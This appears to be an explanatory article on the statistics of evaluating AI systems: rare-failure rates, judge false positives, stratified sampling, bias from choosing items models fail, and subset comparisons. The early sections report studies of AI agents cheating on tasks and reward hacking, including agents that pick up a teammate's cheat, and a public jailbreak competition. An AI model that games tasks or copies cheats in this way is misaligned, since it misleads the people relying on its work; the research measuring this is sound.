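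*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates for 20 models, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the runs were independent, about ten per model would usually be enough to tell those two apart. Distinguishing Astra from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, would take about 16,000 runs per model, so even these scenarios cannot reliably rank the best models. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs.

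Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so developers cannot train models on them, which also makes the scenarios harder for outsiders to check.

The company also runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their safety rules. In one held in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded with 157,308 of them, or 2.8%. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. That is enough data to measure low rates, but the messages amount to far fewer than 5.7 million independent trials, because each person learns from earlier messages. Kaur argues that one person's entire attack should count as one trial.

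### Judge errors

When harmful outputs are rare, even a good judge, human or automated, can wrongly flag more harmless outputs than there are harmful ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, and an automated judge catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless answers. Out of 100,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. The reported harm rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

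If a new model halves the true rate to 0.05%, the reported rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.04%. The false flags obscure the difference, as background disagreement does in an ordinary benchmark. To detect this halving with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 47,000 answers per model with a perfect judge and about 840,000 with the imperfect one.

Repeated sampling makes the problem worse, because one false flag is enough for a request to count as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gives a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. That is close to Qwen2.5-7B's result of 63.9% in the study by Angell and colleagues.

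However, judge errors probably do not explain most of that result. The same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Even if all those flags were wrong, the judge's error rate would be about one in 50,000, which would produce flags on only the same share of requests for the other models. For errors to explain most of the result, the judge would have to make several times as many mistakes on Qwen's answers as on Olmo's, which is possible but would need separate evidence. The comparison between importance sampling and ordinary sampling can't rule this out, since both used the same judge.

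People can remove false positives by reviewing every flagged output. NIST, the US standards institute, did this when it looked for cheating in past evaluations of AI agents. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false positives, and tested it on known cases of cheating to see how many it missed. Neither approach finds every case that an automated judge misses, so UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

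Missed cases also raise the upper bound given by the rule of three. If a judge catches only half the harmful outputs, no flags in 3,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If the judge misses the same share for every model, the ratio between two models' rates stays the same. The comparison becomes misleading if one model's harmful outputs are harder to recognise than the other's.

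*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests for reward hacking without a judge. It builds particular ways of cheating into each task, so software can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for these planted cheats, but an agent may find others.

### Test prompts and real requests

Even a precise rate on test prompts is weak evidence about real use unless the prompts resemble what people send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user messages to chatbots, using two automatic measures of similarity. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages.

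This result is unsurprising, because most people do not ask chatbots for dangerous help. The comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attackers' requests, which matter more for severe harms. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests and thinks creating one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

A clean test sets no limit on harm in use without some assumption about how test prompts relate to real ones, because a model could fail on every request of a kind that the test leaves out. A model may also learn to refuse familiar wording without becoming safer in general. Kaur therefore recommends testing several versions of each request, including in other languages, and types of attack missing from the original test. Even then, to estimate the harm rate over all traffic, an evaluator has to weight the result by how common dangerous requests are.

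The setting can affect a model's behaviour as much as the request does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, some of which could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. A test of single agents could therefore accurately measure how often they cheat alone but greatly underestimate cheating in a team.

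## Building a concentrated test and relating it to ordinary use

An evaluator can concentrate a rare phenomenon in four ways: write the items by hand, search existing text with a rule, keep the items that models get wrong, or divide ordinary inputs into groups and sample each group separately. All four produce more relevant items than an ordinary test set of the same size. They differ in how easily their results can be related to ordinary use, because that requires knowing how often such items occur there.

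Hand-written items have no natural frequency. A search rule such as those in ctxpro provides one, because the evaluator can count how many lines were searched for each item found. This works only if the designers applied the rule they published. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, audited ten widely used benchmarks for tasks such as recommendation and document search. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the population they came from, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe.

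### Weighting each group by its real frequency

Statisticians call the fourth method stratified sampling. Suppose group s makes up a share f_s of ordinary inputs. The evaluator tests n_s random items from it and finds a difference d_s between two models. The estimated overall difference and its variance are:

D = sum of f_s·d_s over all groups

variance of D = sum of f_s²·v_s/n_s over all groups

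Here v_s is the variance of the item scores within the group. For right-or-wrong items, it equals the discordance rate minus d_s². With two groups, the first line is the dilution formula. The test set doesn't need the same mix of items as ordinary use, because the weights restore that mix.

Adding one item to group s lowers the variance by about f_s²·v_s/n_s². For a fixed total number of items, the variance is smallest when this reduction is equal in every group, which happens when n_s is proportional to f_s·√v_s. This is called Neyman allocation.

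In the example from the first section, the phenomenon occurs in 1% of inputs, and one model leads by 20 points on those inputs. The models disagree on 30% of those items and 10% of the others. The square root of v is 0.51 for the rare group and 0.32 for the rest. Multiplying these by the frequencies gives 0.0051 and 0.313, so the rare group should get 1.6% of the items. The table shows what different allocations of 1,000 items would achieve.

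| Rare items | Other items | Standard error, overall difference | Standard error, difference on the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (natural frequency) | 990 | 1.01 points | 16.1 points |
| 16 (best for the overall difference) | 984 | 1.01 points | 12.7 points |
| 100 | 900 | 1.04 points | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 500 | 1.40 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0 | cannot be estimated | 1.6 points |

The best allocation for measuring the overall difference is hardly better than ordinary sampling, because the rare group has so little weight that even a large error in measuring it barely affects the average. With only 16 rare items, however, the minimum detectable effect on the phenomenon is about 36 points, so the test would usually miss the 20-point lead. The right design therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure the overall difference or the difference on the phenomenon. An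 evaluator interested in both can compromise by testing 100 rare items. This raises the standard error of the overall difference by only about 4% but is enough to detect the 20-point lead almost every time.

The calculation changes if the evaluator knows that the two systems behave identically outside the rare group. Every item should then come from that group, and the 50 or so items that suffice to detect d also suffice to detect D, because D is then f·d. Online experiments often meet this condition. When a website tests a feature that few visitors encounter, analysts compare only the visitors it could have affected, a practice called trigger analysis. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, showed how to convert such a result into an effect across all visitors. They warned that practitioners often use the wrong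 formula for ratios such as clicks per page view. Multiplying by the share of affected visitors can give the wrong answer for these ratios, because those visitors may view more pages than others.

The same shortcut would work for a filter that changes a model's answers only to certain requests. It does not work for two separately trained models, which disagree on all kinds of items, so a targeted set alone gives very little evidence about which model is better overall. Li gives a break-even rule for benchmarks that leave out part of a population. If a share W is missing, the overall ranking reverses when the lead on the included part exceeds the lead on the missing part by more than (measured lead)/W. For a 20-point lead on a set that leaves out 99% of inputs, the threshold is 20.2 points, which agrees with the first section's example of a 0.2-point loss elsewhere cancelling such a lead.

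The weights are also specific to one population. DeepL's 25-point gain on German pronouns adds 0.16 points on average in subtitles but would add 0.53 in news, where such pronouns are about three times as common.

### Humanity's First Exam

Keeping the items that models fail makes this conversion much harder, because the mix then depends on which models the designers happened to try. A recent example is the test that Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present in *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The designers built it in four steps:

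1. They wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.
2. They added four variants of each question, for example with different names or a different layout. Each variant also had to defeat at least one model, from a panel now enlarged to seven. This produced 315 families of five questions.
3. Four people answered each original question without tools. The designers dropped the family if fewer than three of them were right, which left 251 families.
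4. Reviewers removed another 115 families for faults such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers, then dropped one variant from each of the remaining 136.

The last step removed 46% of the families that had passed the human check. Selecting items that models fail also picks up faulty items, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. A project that skipped the review would have kept many of these faulty items.

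Kelly and colleagues then collected six answers to every question from each of 18 models. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The main score is much stricter. It estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. One wrong answer among the six lowers a question's contribution to one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers exclude the wrong one.

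The stricter family score widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the family score. Part of this increase is only a change of scale, since the confidence intervals also became about three times as wide. But the gap grew about four and a half times, so the family score separates these two models more clearly.

None of these figures measures how often models fail on easy questions in ordinary use. The best models had an error rate of 2% to 4% on questions chosen because an earlier model had missed them, and the rate would presumably be lower on a random sample of easy questions. Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the final original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models, although the raters worked without calculators and had only one attempt. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how consistent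 people are across repeated attempts and variants.

### The penalty for helping to choose the items

Suppose a designer has 10,000 candidate questions. Models A and B each fail 400 of them, including 100 that both fail, so both are 96% accurate. If the designer keeps only the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 75%.

A panel of several models weakens this effect but does not remove it. One member's vote matters only when the others are split exactly at the threshold. The question then stays in the test if that member fails it and is removed if the member passes. Li proves that a model's own vote therefore can never raise its score, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

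To measure the penalty, Li drew random panels of models from stored results and applied the selection rules of published benchmarks. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, panel members lost 4.07 points in panels of eight and 0.39 in panels of 96. On MMLU, they lost 6.48 points in panels of eight and 1.03 in panels of 64. Scoring different answers from the same models reduced the penalty but did not eliminate it. When the models voted with their answers to one prompt format and were scored on another, members of eight-model panels still lost 1.24 points.

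The penalty can also affect models related to those on the panel. When four of the eight panel models came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel. The effect may have been larger in MMLU-Pro, whose designers removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of those eight were Llama-2 models or close relatives. Li compared pairs of models on all MMLU questions and on those that MMLU-Pro kept. There were 770 pairs in which one model descended from Llama-2-7B and the other was unrelated to the panel, and 315 of them changed order. Only 34 to 44 changed order on random subsets matched for subject, difficulty and answer key.

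MMLU-Pro's designers also reviewed the questions by other means, so the panel may not be the only cause. The ranking of stronger models hardly changed. Excluding the panel's descendants, 35 models scored at least 30% on the kept questions. Li chose that cut-off after the run. Only 7 of the 595 pairs of these models changed order, about as many as on random subsets.

Earlier experiments had found a similar pattern. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language-understanding test sets with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, the researchers trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that most classifiers got right. When a model was tested on a set filtered with its own pretrained version, it never rose in the ranking, and all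 but the weakest models fell, usually by several places.

Filtering with strong models also made the rankings unstable. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none exceeded 45%, compared with 33% for guessing. With scores so close together, a few answers can change a model's rank, so some of the changes in rank were probably noise. The remaining examples were also those human annotators disagreed about most. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

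Choosing questions because models fail them also affects how people interpret a benchmark's first results. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded every question that a leading model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026), so its low initial scores were partly a result of that rule.

In Humanity's First Exam, 16 of the 18 main models came out after the designers had collected the questions, so the direct penalty does not apply to them. Models could still be penalized for belonging to the same family as a panel model. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models took four of the top six places. An effect as small as the 0.66 points on BigCodeBench would explain little of the 4.4-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's best model on single tries, but that estimate comes from programming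 tasks and a different selection rule.

A designer can avoid much of the problem by keeping a random sample of the questions that the panel passed. In the example with 10,000 candidates, B gets 96.9% of the questions that A passed, and A gets all of them. Weighting accuracy on the failed questions by 4% and on the passed ones by 96% recovers the true accuracy of 96% for both models. The weights correct for how the questions were chosen, much as importance sampling corrects for sampling answers from an altered model. The evaluator can then use the failed questions to study weaknesses and still estimate the average over all the candidates.

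### Small subsets and many comparisons

An evaluator who already has a large test set can report scores on subsets of it instead of building a concentrated test, but these subsets often contain very few items. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (Küpers, 2026) describes a planned translation test for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related languages of Namibia and Angola. It will have 600 English items, with at least 30 for each of 11 phenomena such as negation and pronoun reference. The main ranking will use 180 items that developers promise not to look at during development, with only about nine per phenomenon.

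Küpers declines to rank systems on those nine items. The leaderboard will show the scores for each phenomenon only as hints about where a system is weak, with confidence intervals and a warning. That caution is justified. The planned main measure, chrF++, scores a translation by the characters and words it shares with a reference. Küpers notes that differences below about 3 points are often indistinguishable from chance on test sets of roughly 180 items. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the corresponding figure for nine items is about 13 points. If people instead marked each translation right or wrong, the exact version of McNemar's test would require, for a significant difference, that one system win at least six of the nine items and lose none, or win eight and lose one.

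Humanity's First Exam has the same difficulty in its reasoning and language category, which contains 18 families. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score is 88.9%, with a confidence interval from 72% to 100%. All nine leading models score within that interval.

Testing many subsets adds false alarms. If two systems are equally good and an evaluator tests 11 independent subsets at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 43%. Ten equally good systems form 45 pairs, which gives 495 comparisons, and about 25 of these would be significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This is practical when each subset is a proper targeted set. For 11 phenomena, it raises the number of items needed to detect the 20-point lead from about 50 to about 88 per phenomenon.

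Picking out the largest difference after seeing the results is worse, because chance alone can produce a large one. Suppose two equally good models disagree on 30% of items, and an evaluator compares them on 11 subsets of 16 items each. On the subset that favors it most, the first model will lead by about 20 percentage points on average, as much as the real lead in the running example.

Published tables make it tempting to pick out a subset after seeing the results. Kelly and colleagues ran 21 models with more and with less reasoning and report scores in four categories. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 14.2 points lower on vision questions with more reasoning. This is the largest drop among 84 comparisons, so it needs to be confirmed on new questions before anyone builds a theory on it. An evaluator can guard against mistaking chance differences for real ones by naming the important subsets in advance,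 or by searching for differences in one half of the items and testing them on the other half.

### Searching for weak areas automatically

To name subsets in advance, evaluators have to know where to look, and broad topic labels can help. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier analysis of MATH in which a model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. They wanted much finer categories that nobody has to write by hand.

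Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another model gives each feature a short description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". LongPPL relies on a model's probabilities to find relevant tokens, whereas this method relies on a model's internal activity to find relevant questions. The score for a feature is:

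feature score = (sum of item score × activation) / (sum of activation)

A question on which the feature is strongly active therefore counts more. The total activation also measures how well a benchmark covers the feature. When applied to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, the method found 314 features that no benchmark covered, including some about legal compliance and explaining an assistant's limits. One of the lowest-scoring features was about politely rejecting inappropriate requests.

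A low score does not establish a weakness. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may simply be active on the hardest questions. For example, "Mathematical addition operator in calculations" was among the weak areas, but a model can fail a competition problem containing a plus sign for many reasons other than addition. Some features will also have low scores by chance, since there are more than 45,000 for Llama.

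They also checked the method by removing the questions most closely tied to the worst features, which raised the median feature score by 1.3%. Some rise was to be expected, because removing badly answered questions tends to raise scores however one finds them. The method is best used to suggest targeted sets, which the evaluator then has to build and test with new items. It cannot find a gap in anything the model has no feature for.

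Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, instead summarise a whole benchmark in one number, called Harmony. They group the questions into 2 to 20 clusters on which a model makes similar predictions. For each cluster i, w is its share of the questions and a is the model's accuracy on it, while μ is the overall accuracy and k the number of clusters:

K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

p_i = w_i·K_i / (sum of w·K over all clusters)

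Harmony = −(sum of p_i·log p_i)/log k

The value b adjusts to the typical spread of accuracies. Harmony is 1 when all the p values are equal and near 0 when one cluster dominates. The researchers computed it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Biology dominated ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Removing very similar questions changed accuracy significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony but hardly at all on those with high Harmony.

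Harmony can be high even when a model has the kind of gap the formula is meant to reveal. Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 90% on microbiology and 50% on plant biology. If these were two clusters of equal size, both would be 20 points from the mean, so they would get equal weight and Harmony would be a perfect 1. Accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on three equal clusters get the same Harmony (0.98) as accuracies of 40%, 70% and 100%, because b grows with the spread.

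Harmony is also poorly suited to rare phenomena, and a plain table of subset sizes and scores is more informative. A benchmark whose two clusters hold 1% and 99% of the questions has a Harmony of only 0.08 even if the model is equally accurate on both, though that mix may reflect ordinary use well. With at most 20 clusters, a phenomenon that rare may not get its own.

### A concentrated test that found little

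Sometimes a concentrated test shows that the rare cases are not much of a problem. BLiMP is a standard English grammar test made of contrastive pairs, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man". Most of its words are common, so a model might score well on it and still fail on rare words. In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt the test as FreqBLiMP. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with words from a chosen frequency range and kept the grammatical contrast intact. For example, "Irene hired that man" became "Irene revitalized that procurator".

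They made three versions and measured the accuracy of four open models on each.

| Words used | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 79.7% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Replaced with common words | 72.5% | 73.8% | 72.7% | 75.3% |
| Replaced with rare words | 71.7% | 72.8% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Replaced with very rare words | 70.8% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 74.9% |

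Going from common to very rare replacements lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.2 points. The models assigned much lower overall probability to sentences with very rare words, but their preference for the grammatical version had almost no correlation with word frequency. Replacing the original words lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.2 points, even when the new words were common. White and Arase attribute this drop partly to less natural sentences, since random replacements often produce odd combinations of words.

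Without the version that used common replacements, an evaluator would have compared the original with the version that used very rare words, found a drop of 7 to 9 points and attributed the whole drop to rarity. Any test that edits ordinary items to concentrate a phenomenon needs a similar control, because the editing itself can make the items harder.

The average effect was small, but some constructions showed larger ones. From common to very rare words, accuracy on agreement between words such as "that" and their nouns fell by 3.6 points, while accuracy on one other construction rose by 2.8. Mistral-7B's lead over Llama-3.1-8B also grew, from 2.1 points on the original test to 2.8 with common replacements and 4.1 with very rare ones, though Mistral-7B was the best of the four models in every version.
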